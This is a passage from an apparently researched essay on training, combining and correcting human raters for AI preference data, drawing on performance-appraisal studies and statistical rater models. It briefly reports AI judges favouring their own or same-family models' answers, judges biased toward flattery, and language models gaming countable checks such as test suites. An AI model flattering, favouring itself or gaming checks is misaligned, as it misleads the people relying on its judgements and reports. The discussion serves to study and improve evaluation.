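- **Answer B:** "I could be wrong, but poor sleep might make people tired. Stress or an illness could be causing it, and I can't tell which from what you've said."

Answer A gets a 2. Its certainty that poor sleep causes tiredness is justified, but it rules out illness without grounds. It doesn't invent evidence, so it doesn't get a 1. Answer B gets a 3 because it expresses doubt about something well established. But a rater could reasonably argue for a 4, since it also explains why the cause is uncertain, as the top anchor does.

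The disagreement over B shows a fault in the scale, which treats two different mistakes, false confidence and needless doubt, as one dimension. The scaling step might have revealed this problem. If five people had rated the anchor with the doubtful date 1 and five had rated it 4, its average would have been 2.5 and its standard deviation 1.5, so the developer would have dropped it.

A better form would have one question on whether the answer expresses doubt where it should and another on whether it states settled facts plainly. Answer A fails the first and passes the second, while Answer B does the opposite. Raters would also need a short note for each prompt listing what is settled and what is not, because a rater who doesn't know that the date is certain can't tell the third anchor from the fourth.

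## Training raters to share a standard

Two raters may disagree about which answers deserve a 4 even when the rubric is well written, so employers have tried training raters as well as improving the form. The first courses told supervisors which mistakes to avoid, and often did not make their ratings more accurate. Later courses taught supervisors to recognise good and poor work, and these worked better. Some AI projects now train their raters in much the same way.

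### Warning raters about halo and leniency

In rater error training, a trainer defines halo and leniency errors, shows examples and tells raters to avoid these errors. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) traces the method to the 1940s. By the 1970s it had grown into workshops where raters rated a videotaped performance and learned which errors they had made.

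The workshops reduced these errors, but before 1981 only three published studies had checked whether the ratings also became more accurate. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy. A year later, Bernardin and Pence found that people who had taken error training rated less accurately than people with no training.

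Bernardin and Buckley argued in 1981 that courses warning raters about leniency and halo teach them what a set of ratings should look like, not how to judge work. Trainees lower their scores to avoid leniency and spread them out to avoid halo, whether or not the original scores were wrong. High scores can be right, because employers try to hire good people and weak employees often leave. A supervisor who lowers deserved high scores, or spreads out scores that were rightly equal, makes the ratings less accurate.

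*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) pooled 10 studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of .05 between measures of rating errors and measures of accuracy. A drop in halo and leniency errors after a training course is therefore almost no evidence that the trainees judge better.

### A frame-of-reference session

Bernardin and Buckley proposed teaching raters a shared standard instead. In their version of frame-of-reference training, as Stamoulis describes it, a session has five steps:

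1. Trainees read a job description and discuss what the job requires.
2. They read three short accounts of employees at work, one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory. Workers and supervisors have scored these accounts in advance.
3. Each trainee rates the three employees and writes down the reasons.
4. The trainer reveals the correct ratings and explains each one.
5. The group discusses where its ratings differed from the correct ones, and why.

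A developer could teach the previous section's uncertainty scale by having a trainer explain the correct ratings for sample answers. A trainee might give a 4 to the answer that told a tired user "You are not ill", because it sounds reassuring. The trainer would explain that it gets a 2 because nothing the user wrote rules out illness. The explanation matters more than the number, since the trainee will have to apply the same reasoning to answers the trainer has never seen.

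Researchers have run training sessions lasting from 30 minutes to two days. Stamoulis thinks sessions must include discussion of examples of good and poor work on each quality, and practice with feedback that explains the correct scores. An early version by Bernardin and Pence had no practice or feedback. Its ratings were more accurate than those from error training, but no more accurate than those of untrained raters.

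Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient, while error training only reduced halo. People who took both were less accurate than those who took accuracy training alone, so adding a warning about halo to accuracy training may do harm. In a 1988 study by Hedge and Kavanagh, frame-of-reference training slightly improved accuracy but increased halo.

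Some early comparisons with error training gave frame-of-reference training an unfair advantage. In one, frame-of-reference training lasted about 30 minutes and error training about 15. In several, only the frame-of-reference group got practice with feedback. Stamoulis tried to give both courses a similar format and still found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy on three of four measures.

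### Measuring accuracy against expert scores

Researchers can measure a rater's accuracy only against scores they treat as correct. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977) had 14 experts carefully rate taped performances. Their agreement was extremely high (.97), so the study used their average scores as the standard for judging 146 student raters. These averages are still opinions, so if the experts share a bias, the trainee who copies it will look the most accurate.

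Suppose experts and a rater called Leo score two AI answers on a seven-point scale:

| Answer and quality | Experts | Leo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correctness | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| A, clarity | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| B, correctness | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| B, clarity | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The average squared difference is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4, or 2.5. In 1955 Lee Cronbach showed how to split such a figure into four parts:

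| Component | Experts | Leo | Share of the 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation: the overall level | Average of 4 | Average of 5 | 1² = 1.00 |
| Differential elevation: differences between answers | B is better by 1 | A and B are equal | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Stereotype accuracy: differences between qualities | Clarity is higher by 1 | Clarity is higher by 2 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy: each answer's own strengths and weaknesses | A's correctness is 1 lower than the other three parts predict | Exactly as predicted | 1² = 1.00 |

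The second and third rows use 0.5 because each answer or quality is half the gap from the average. For the last row, the experts' overall average is 4, and answer A and correctness are each 0.5 below it, so the predicted score for A's correctness is 3. The experts gave it a 2. The same calculation with Leo's scores gives 4, which is the score he gave. The other three scores are also off by 1 in one direction or the other, so the average squared error is 1.

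If Leo learned to be less lenient and took a point off every score, his error would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. But he would still think A and B equally good and miss that A is the incorrect one. A developer who only asks him to choose between answers needs him to see the differences between them, both overall and on each quality. His leniency doesn't need correcting for that task, because it cancels out when he compares answers.

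### How much it helps

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled studies to compare four kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the findings on frame-of-reference training with more than four times as many studies. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by .83 standard deviations in the first review and .50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and 69% on the second. I would rely on the second because it has far more evidence.

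Roch and colleagues found that one of the largest gains in accuracy was on a measure of Borman's that correlates a rater's scores with the experts'. Stamoulis objects that this doesn't really measure accuracy, since a rater who scores everyone two points too high can still get a perfect correlation. This is a serious problem for appraisals, where a score may decide a raise, but it matters much less for choosing between AI answers.

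In a workshop that Fay and Latham tested in 1982, trainees spent four hours rating behaviour on videotape, finding similar behaviour in their own workplaces, discussing their errors and thinking of ways to avoid them, according to the National Research Council. Untrained raters made errors one and a half to three times as large as the trainees' errors. The workshop focused on careful observation and gave no examples of how scores should be distributed, so it avoided the worst fault of error training. But Murphy and Balzer found that rating errors are almost unrelated to accuracy, so the difference probably overstates how much better the trainees judged.

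### Doubts from outside the laboratory

Most research on rater training was done in laboratories, often with students who rated strangers on video. The National Research Council says the effects of training in these studies are typically not large and may not last. Murphy and Cleveland thought training helps when raters lack knowledge, but doubted it makes overall ratings more accurate. A supervisor who gives a weak employee a good score to avoid a quarrel may already know the standard.

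Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts a month. They had 85 students and 42 employees rate a fictitious office worker on video before training, just after it and a month later. Among students who took frame-of-reference training, the average distance from the experts' score for the worker's main tasks fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, on a nine-point scale. Among untrained students, it fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and stayed there. Among employees who took a longer course, which also covered observation and rating errors, it fell from 0.7 to 0.2, compared with a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 among untrained employees.

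These results are encouraging, but the groups had fewer than 20 people each, and people joined them according to when they were free. The videos also showed the same five days of work each time, in a different order, so we don't know whether the trainees could have applied what they learned to a different employee.

A randomised trial with professionals was less encouraging. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on the results from any of the four assessment forms, possibly because surgeons already agree on what a good knot looks like. Bernardin and Buckley had expected training to help mainly people with unusual standards, but Stamoulis tested that idea and found no sign of it in his measures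 of accuracy.

### Why labelling may suit this training better

Raters of AI answers work much like the students in these experiments, so the doubt about laboratory research is less serious for them. Their training is also easier to organise. A developer can have experts score 50 AI answers once and use them to train every new rater, whereas nobody can prepare expert scores for a year of an employee's work. The developer can reuse some of those answers months later to check whether any rater's standard has drifted. The training also takes little time per judgement. A 90-minute course works out at about 11 minutes per employee for a supervisor who rates eight people, but about 7 seconds per prompt for a contractor who ranks answers to 800 prompts.

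Keeping a diary is one part of appraisal training that raters of AI answers mostly don't need. Bernardin and Buckley wanted supervisors to keep a diary of what employees did, and in a 1977 study Bernardin and Walter credited diaries with making student raters agree more about their instructors. Diaries help people who must remember months of behaviour, but raters of AI answers can reread the text.

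The variety of the work is a bigger obstacle. A supervisor learns the standard for one kind of job, while a rater may go from a tax question to a love poem in five minutes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training carries over to a new task, though with a simple computer game rather than chatbot answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of ten and had them compare pairs of a vehicle's short routes across a grid. One group learned to prefer the route that earned more points, another the route that showed better decisions, and a control group learned no rule. Both trained groups had a worked example and practice with feedback.

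Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the control group did. When the researchers repeated the training with people who then judged a different game, only the points rule carried over. They suspect that learning the decisions rule, which was harder, and then a new game tired people out. In the first game, training on the decisions rule helped an algorithm learn a good reward function more often, but training on the points rule did not, even though people followed that rule more closely too.

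### How AI projects prepare their raters

Some recent projects train raters in a way that is very close to the middle of a frame-of-reference session. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), five people scored chatbot replies to users with delusions for safety and empathy. They first judged practice examples and saw the correct answer and a written justification after each one. *MedMeta* (2026), which tests how well models summarise medical research, also showed its raters correct scores with the reasons highlighted.

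Other projects put more weight on a qualification test:

- For *MENLO* (2025), which rates how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, the researchers explained the guidelines in live sessions. Raters then had to match the researchers' own scores on 80% of practice items, and those who fell short had to retrain. The practice items were in English, so they could show whether someone understood the rules but not whether that person could judge tone in Finnish.
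- For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), raters of AI feedback on fiction took a tutorial and a quiz based on three stories that experts had already judged. The researchers checked agreement and working time after every batch, and had other people redo about 360 responses.
- For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 people labelled the sentiment of comments about an uprising in Bangladesh. All of them passed the entry test, which required a kappa of at least .65. The researchers then mixed in known items at a rate of 2%, and anyone whose agreement dropped too far had to stop, retrain and qualify again.

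If only 2% of items have known answers, drift is slow to detect. Someone who labels 500 comments sees only about ten such items, too few to tell a real decline from chance. Retraining the whole group on the same set of items at regular intervals would make drift easier to detect.

*Thomson* (2026) recommends a calibration round before the main work. Raters label the same items independently and discuss their disagreements as a group, and the developer then rewrites the guidelines. According to the paper, skipping this round is the most common cause of poor agreement. The advice is sensible because the disagreements may reveal faults in the guidelines as well as in the raters. But a group can also settle on the view of its most confident member, so the developer should read the arguments as well as record the decision.

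None of these projects was designed to compare trained raters with an untrained group, so high agreement afterwards could come from the training, better guidelines or a test that admitted only people who already agreed. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that OpenAI's screened raters agreed with each other 76% of the time, while Anthropic researchers saw 63% agreement among theirs. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so this comparison can't show how much the screening raised agreement.

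There appear to be no controlled trials of frame-of-reference training for people who compare chatbot answers, though such trials would be fairly easy to run. A developer could randomly assign 200 new raters either to a session with practice and feedback or to the same amount of time reading the guidelines. The raters would then compare answers on new topics, right afterward and again a month later, and their choices would be checked against those of experts who had no part in writing the course. Until then, the case for such training rests mainly on the appraisal research.

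### What a shared standard removes

Bernardin and Buckley designed their training to get raters with unusual standards to adopt the organisation's. That is reasonable for an employer, who is entitled to decide what good work is. But a developer who collects preference data often wants to learn what other people think is good, and training can lead raters to apply a shared standard instead of their own.

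Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a warm answer to a curt one, so that two random raters agree 52% of the time. The developer then runs a course that always treats the curt answer as correct, and afterwards 90 of the 100 choose it. Agreement rises to 82%, which makes the data look much better. But the raters may like warm answers as much as before, and the reward model will now learn the developer's preference from labels that appear to show the raters' own.

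Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who have no settled opinions. These raters are probably the easiest to influence. Training can help raters who misunderstood the question. But if a rater had no preference to begin with, training only supplies one, and the rater's new consistency then looks like a firm opinion.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people who judge an AI agent's behaviour partly by what they believe the agent can do. It recommends telling them about the agent's real limitations, and distinguishes this from manipulation by whether the examples they see are representative or hide the agent's failures. Similarly, telling chatbot raters that a model often invents citations gives them useful information, but showing them only practice cases in which the friendlier answer loses teaches them to prefer the less friendly one.

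Standardising raters is therefore acceptable when the question has a right answer, such as whether a dose is correct or whether a response did what the user asked. It is also acceptable when raters apply a rule the developer has openly adopted, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons. The developer is then responsible for the rule, and nobody should describe the labels as public opinion.

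Training raters to share a standard is not acceptable when the developer wants to know what people value or enjoy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, and neither is mistaken. For such questions, training should only explain the task and the facts.

Many judgements depend on both facts and values. Whether an answer about drugs is harmful depends on what the drugs do and on how much risk adults should be free to take. Experts can teach raters only about the first, so a developer could ask about the two separately and train raters only on what the drugs do. It should also keep the labels raters gave before the calibration discussion. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* does something like this by recording both raters' original labels and their confidence alongside the final decision. A developer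 with this record can later check whether the disagreements that training removed were mistakes or differences in values.

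## Combining raters and correcting for their habits

A developer can ask several people to judge the same answer and combine their verdicts, instead of trying to change how they judge. Averaging is good at reducing errors that raters make independently, but it doesn't reduce errors they all share. Statistical models can also estimate how strict or accurate each rater is and adjust for it, if enough raters have judged the same answers.

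### What each extra rater adds

In the classic review, two supervisors' ratings correlated at .52. Out of every 100 units of variance, then, the supervisors have 52 in common and 48 belong to the individual rater. If an employer averages three supervisors, the shared 52 units stay, while the separate parts partly cancel and shrink to 48/3, or 16. The average has a reliability of 52/68, or .76. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the general formula in 1910:

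reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. With r = .52, five supervisors reach .84.

The gains shrink quickly, with reliability rising by .24 from one supervisor to three but only .08 from three to five. How many raters a developer needs depends mostly on how reliable a single rater is. Four supervisors are enough to reach a reliability of .80, but it would take eight of HealthBench's physicians, whose marks on a single criterion correlated at roughly .36.

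Few employees have even four supervisors who know their work well. Those supervisors may each have seen different behavior, and Jackson and colleagues point out that part of their disagreement is then real information, which an average hides. Averaging suits AI answers better because any number of people can read the same text.

Having several raters judge each pair costs more money. A budget of 10,000 judgements covers 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. For training, judging more pairs once each is often reasonable, because fitting a reward model to thousands of pairs already averages out many careless errors. For a test set, several judgements per item make more sense, because one wrong label counts against every model that gets the item right.

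### When raters make the same mistake

The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything that raters have in common as quality. Suppose that 21 of the 52 shared units come from a shared liking for long answers, and only 31 from quality. Each rater's errors then total 69 units, 21 of them shared, so two raters' errors correlate at 21/69, or about .3.

| Raters averaged | Reliability according to the formula | Share of the variance that is quality |
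|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .31 |
| 3 | .76 | .46 |
| 5 | .84 | .50 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .60 |

The average of five raters looks 84% reliable, but only half of its variance reflects quality. The earlier calculation for strained raters expresses this loss as an equivalent number of independent raters. Five raters whose errors correlate at ρ = .3 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × .3), or about 2.3 independent ones. Hiring more raters can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

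Majority votes have the same limit. In the earlier example, two raters agree 73% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each is right on 84% of pairs, and a majority of five is right on 97%. But if all raters wrongly prefer the longer, more confident answer on a fifth of the pairs, a majority of five is right on only 75%, and no panel of such raters can exceed 80%.

If every rater adds half a point to a long answer, the average of a thousand raters is still half a point too high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who worry about strain as a shared bias, add that quality control based on agreement can't remove such a bias, since raters who share it agree with each other. The developer needs somebody who judges differently, and one person who looks up the facts may be more useful than fifty who skim.

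### Estimating how strict each rater is

The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates the severity of every rater together with the quality of everything they rated. For a simple pass or fail, it looks like this:

ln(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater

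An answer whose quality exceeds the difficulty by 1 passes 73% of the time with a rater of average severity (0) and 50% of the time with a rater of severity 1. For scales with more than two scores, the model adds a term for each step from one score to the next.

The idea is easiest to see with plain subtraction. Three invented raters each score two of four answers on a seven-point scale:

| Answer | Omar | Ines | Ruth | Plain average | Corrected to Ines's level |
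|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | | | 6.0 | 3 |
| Second | 7 | 4 | | 5.5 | 4 |
| Third | | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Fourth | | | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |

Omar and Ines both scored the second answer, and Omar gave it 3 points more. Ruth gave the third answer 1 point more than Ines did. If we take 3 points off Omar's scores and 1 point off Ruth's, all the scores are on Ines's scale. The first and fourth answers tied for the best average, but after the correction the fourth is the best and the first ties for the worst. Omar and Ruth never scored the same answer, and we can compare them only because each scored an answer that Ines also scored.

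Without Ines's scores, we would know only that Omar gave a 6 and a 7 and Ruth gave a 4 and a 6. No formula could then determine whether Omar is more lenient or had better answers. Assigning answers to raters at random would help, because over hundreds of answers each rater's share should be about equally good. With small batches, though, raters must score some of the same answers.

One shared answer is too few, because the 3-point difference between Omar and Ines could come from taste or chance. If these move each score by about 1 point, the difference on a single answer is uncertain by about 1.4 points, and the average difference over 20 shared answers by about 0.3. Subtraction also fails near the top of the scale, where Omar can't score above 7. The Rasch model works better there because it estimates the probability of each score. Neither method shows whether Ines herself is too severe,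 so the developer still needs a few answers with trusted scores.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* offers an example of a well-linked design. Nine physicians each marked the AI answers to 1,000 medical questions. All nine received the same 200 questions, and each of the other 3,600 went to two of them. A tenth physician also marked the common set and broke ties on the rest. The common questions made up a fifth of the work for each of the nine, and they allow a direct comparison between any two of the ten physicians.

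### Estimating how accurate each rater is

A rater's severity cancels out when the same person compares two answers, so preference data need a different correction. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers:

1. Take the majority's choice on each item as the provisional answer.
2. Count how often each rater matches the provisional answers.
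3. Decide every item again, giving more weight to the raters who matched more often.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

If a rater is right with probability p, and equally likely to be wrong in either direction, their vote gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so one rater of the first kind outvotes two of the second. The full method also separates kinds of error, so it corrects a rater who often calls safe answers harmful differently from one who overlooks harmful answers.

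The procedure begins with the majority, so it is vulnerable to shared mistakes. Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer answer and the other two check the facts. Whenever the longer answer is false, the majority is wrong, and the calculation counts the two careful raters as mistaken. It may then give their judgments the least weight. Including some pairs with known answers reduces this risk.

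Another approach adds a reliability term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(a × (r(A) − r(B)))

The number a is different for each rater. With a reward gap of 1, a rater with a = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, one with a = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and one with a = 0 chooses at random. Training estimates the rewards and the raters' reliabilities together, so it can learn less from the random rater without anyone having to exclude that person.

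All of these models need many judgements from each rater. Someone who is right 84% of the time could easily score anywhere from 70% to 95% on 20 items. PRISM participants typically had only six conversations each, which may be why information about individual participants barely helped Chen, Zheng and Zhu predict their choices. A contractor who compares hundreds of pairs would give such a model far more data. Even so, better predictions of raters' choices would not prove that the reward model scored answers more accurately.

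### What happens to minority views

Rater models can't separate an unusual taste from a mistake. Suppose 80% of people prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer brief ones. If a developer trains on every individual vote, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(80/20), or 1.39, in favour of detail. If the developer first reduces every five votes to a majority verdict, detail wins 94% of the time and the gap doubles to 2.79. The larger gap pushes the language model much harder towards detail, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

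A reliability term can be worse for the minority than a majority vote. A rater in the minority who consistently prefers brief answers will disagree with the estimated rewards most of the time, and the best-fitting value of a may be negative. The model then treats this rater's vote for an answer as evidence against it. That makes sense if the rater has mixed up the two buttons, but not if they simply have different tastes, so a developer should look at any rater with a negative value before using the results.

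Developers can also weight groups of raters to match the people who will use the model. Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of users but only 10% of raters, and 70% of people over 60 prefer a plain answer, compared with 40% of younger people. Without weights, 43% of the raters prefer the plain answer. If each older rater's vote counts three times and each younger rater's about 0.78 times, the figure rises to 49%, the same as in a representative panel. The weighted result is less precise, however, because a panel of 1,000 raters with these weights is about as informative as a representative panel of 690.

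Existing data may need such weights. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, earlier research found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with people who are Western, white, college-educated and young. But weighting can't do much for a group with only a handful of raters. It also treats the members of a group as interchangeable, though Ali and colleagues found a lot of disagreement within every group they studied.

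Weighting also reduces raters' votes to a single verdict. The same review describes "jury learning", which keeps dissenting raters' views instead of reducing them to a majority label. It also describes research in which models that preserved individual perspectives did better than majority voting on subjective tasks. At a minimum, a developer should store every vote with a code for the rater, so that it can calculate a majority later without losing the individual votes.

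### Calibration meetings: information or conformity?

Employers usually adjust ratings in meetings rather than with formulas. The calibration committees described earlier tended to bring the ratings of generous and harsh supervisors closer together. A committee can do that without learning anything about the employees, just by noticing that one team's average is unusually high. Greater agreement among the managers afterwards doesn't show that they learned anything, because agreement rises both when a colleague supplies a missing fact and when people give in.

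A better test is whether the revised ratings agree more with the judgements of people who were not in the discussion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a similar test with researchers rather than managers. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The analysis compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard that person's discussion.

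Among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement with the other pair rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging could not. But each of these figures is based on between 44 and 70 comparisons, and differences of this size could be due to chance. Across all preferences, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after.

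Discussion may mainly have shown the researchers which of their opinions to trust, because the preferences they called strong afterwards were not all the same ones as before. The transcripts suggest why talking helps only sometimes. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. A partner can quickly correct either problem. In another 21%, the researchers valued importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and more facts would not resolve that. In one such case, the first researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while the second found it unoriginal. They agreed to disagree, but the first still moderated their view and gave the two rival proposals equal scores.

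It therefore seems wise to have managers and AI raters record their scores before they meet, bring evidence to the meeting rather than verdicts, and revise their scores in private if they want to. A developer who keeps both the original and revised scores can also repeat the comparison with outsiders.

### AI judges as additional raters

An AI judge can be added to the panel as another rater, with its own severity and mistakes. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, argue that researchers should check AI labels as they would check a human coder's. In their demonstrations on business texts, changing the wording of a concept, the prompt or the model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

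Camuffo and colleagues recommend pooling judgements over several runs, prompts and models. These are not equally valuable, because five runs of one model are like five ratings from the same supervisor, which average out passing moods but leave the supervisor's opinions untouched. They cite research on business plans in which pooling across models, prompts and assigned roles came closer to experts' views than single AI judgements did. Different models may still share errors, for example because they learned from similar text, and if so the limit of 1/ρ applies to them too.

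High average accuracy does not make an AI judge safe. According to the same paper, a judge can be 95% accurate and still badly distort a statistical result if its errors correlate with something the researcher is studying. In preference data, a judge that was wrong 5% of the time, always in favour of flattery, would teach a model to flatter, while a judge with twice as many errors might do little harm if they were random.

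AI judges share some human habits. Many are sensitive to order, much like the painting specialists who favoured whichever picture was labelled A. In Baig and colleagues' tests, swapping two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points on average, although for some models much of that was ordinary variation between runs. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the bias.

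Other habits are peculiar to AI judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other companies did. Judges also tended to favour answers by models from their own family. Human contractors don't have their own answers among those being rated, and a developer can avoid the favouritism in AI judges by using judges from another family. The physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine AI judges declined in at most 0.51% of cases. This overconfidence is harder to fix than the favouritism because the judge doesn't signal when a person should take over.

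Where an answer is clearly right or wrong, an AI judge can still be about as good as an expert. The best judge in the German study, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of .694, while a single physician agreed with the consensus of the others at .709.

AI judges do much worse on questions of professional taste. Baig and colleagues turned their researchers' scores into a test of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers would have preferred the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of 19 AI models, chose the one that researcher preferred in 60% of pairs. The other models were statistically close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading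 models on general tests of AI agents.

Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points. A stricter estimate of the human figure is 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The human figure also applies only to pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear winner. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on just 53% of ordinary pairs, so they had little shared taste for a model to learn.

A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model tested improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

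Some of the models' errors came from a habit that can be corrected. In 18 pairs, both proposals were written in response to the same question. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that hiding a distracting cue may work better than telling a judge to ignore it.

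Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that five leading models rated as more novel when asked about novelty separately (correlations of .36 to .51). The models' overall preferences were almost unrelated to their novelty ratings and instead followed their ratings of importance, which barely predicted what the researchers liked. A developer might therefore learn more from an AI judge's answers to separate questions than from its overall verdict, though this still needs to be confirmed on new pairs.

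Dawid and Skene's weights suggest how much such a judge should count. A rater who is right 77% of the time gets a weight of 1.21, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One researcher's vote is then worth about three votes from judges as good as Fable 5, as long as the three make their mistakes independently, which three copies of Fable 5 would not do.

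## Human judgement against countable results

An employer who distrusts ratings can count something instead, such as units sold or calls answered. An AI developer can likewise run a program a model wrote and check automatically whether it passes a set of tests. Halo and leniency can't affect these results. But somebody has to choose what to count, and people whose pay depends on a count often find ways to raise it without doing better work. Language models do this too, and they can find more ways than people do.

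### What a measure leaves out and lets in

Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, names two faults that any measure can have. A measure is deficient if it leaves out part of what matters, and contaminated if it includes something that doesn't. Sales figures are a deficient measure of a salesperson who also trains new colleagues, and they are contaminated by territory, because some districts have richer customers. Ratings have both faults too. A supervisor's liking for an employee contaminates the rating, and the rating is deficient if the supervisor never sees part of the work.

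The automatic checks that developers use have the same faults. A program's tests usually don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code. They also measure something irrelevant if they fail a correct program for printing an extra space.

The National Research Council calls the distinction between objective and subjective measures false, and warns that it creates too much confidence in objective measures and unjustified suspicion of subjective ones. Somebody always has to judge which parts of a job matter. An army and a car dealership may value the same repair by the same mechanic differently, because the army also cares about military bearing. Even a complete list of tasks doesn't remove the need for this judgement. One study found that infantrymen spent less than half their working time on the technical tasks they had trained for.

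The council's best example comes from the Second World War. Military psychologists designed a test for choosing bombardiers, and the military used it to select aircrews because high scorers also did well in training. Several years into the war, officials became concerned that few bombs were hitting their targets. A follow-up study by Jenkins, published in 1946, found that test scores did not correlate with hitting the target. The test had been checked against success in training, which was easy to record, when the military needed to predict accuracy in combat. A reward model can fail in the same way if it accurately predicts raters' choices but the raters choose the wrong answers.

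### How far ratings and counts agree

If supervisors' ratings and countable results both measured performance well, they would agree closely. Heneman (1984) searched more than 50 years of research and found only 23 studies, with 3,178 workers, that compared ratings with results such as output. The average correlation was .27, even after correction for unreliability. The 90% interval ran from −.07 to .61, so the two may have been unrelated in some workplaces and fairly strongly related in others.

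The corrected figure in the US Army project described earlier was somewhat higher, at .36. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer and colleagues, 1995) pooled later research as well and found an average of .39 after correction. Agreement was closer when both measures covered the same aspect of the work. There is no particular reason to expect a rating of teamwork to match a count of units produced. The National Research Council had complained that Heneman's review didn't make clear whether the measures it compared covered the same aspect.

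These low correlations show that an employer who replaces ratings with counts will reward different people, but they don't show which measure is at fault. Suppose that ratings and counts each correlate .60 with true performance and their errors are unrelated. They will then correlate .60 × .60, or .36, with each other. The result will be the same if the count is perfect and the rating correlates only .36 with true performance, or the other way round.

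Scores on a measure can also change when something depends on them. Gottfredson calls this susceptibility to compromise, and cites Bartlett's 1983 report that scores collected for research were sometimes uncorrelated with scores on the same measure collected for appraisal. A correlation from a research project is therefore weak evidence of how well a measure will work once people's pay depends on it.

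### When people are paid for the count

Steven Kerr described the basic problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples is the university, which hopes its professors will teach well but rewards them mainly for research.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives two examples from business. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers agreed to, and mechanics misled customers into paying for repairs they didn't need. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992, as California officials prepared to close its repair shops across the state.

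A US job-training programme for poor people shows in more detail how such gaming develops. From 1982, more than 620 local centres ran the programme, and those with good results received somewhat larger budgets. The Department of Labor wanted the training to raise people's lifetime earnings above what they would have earned without it. Measuring that is slow and expensive. An experiment at only 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department therefore counted how many trainees had a job on the day they officially left the programme.

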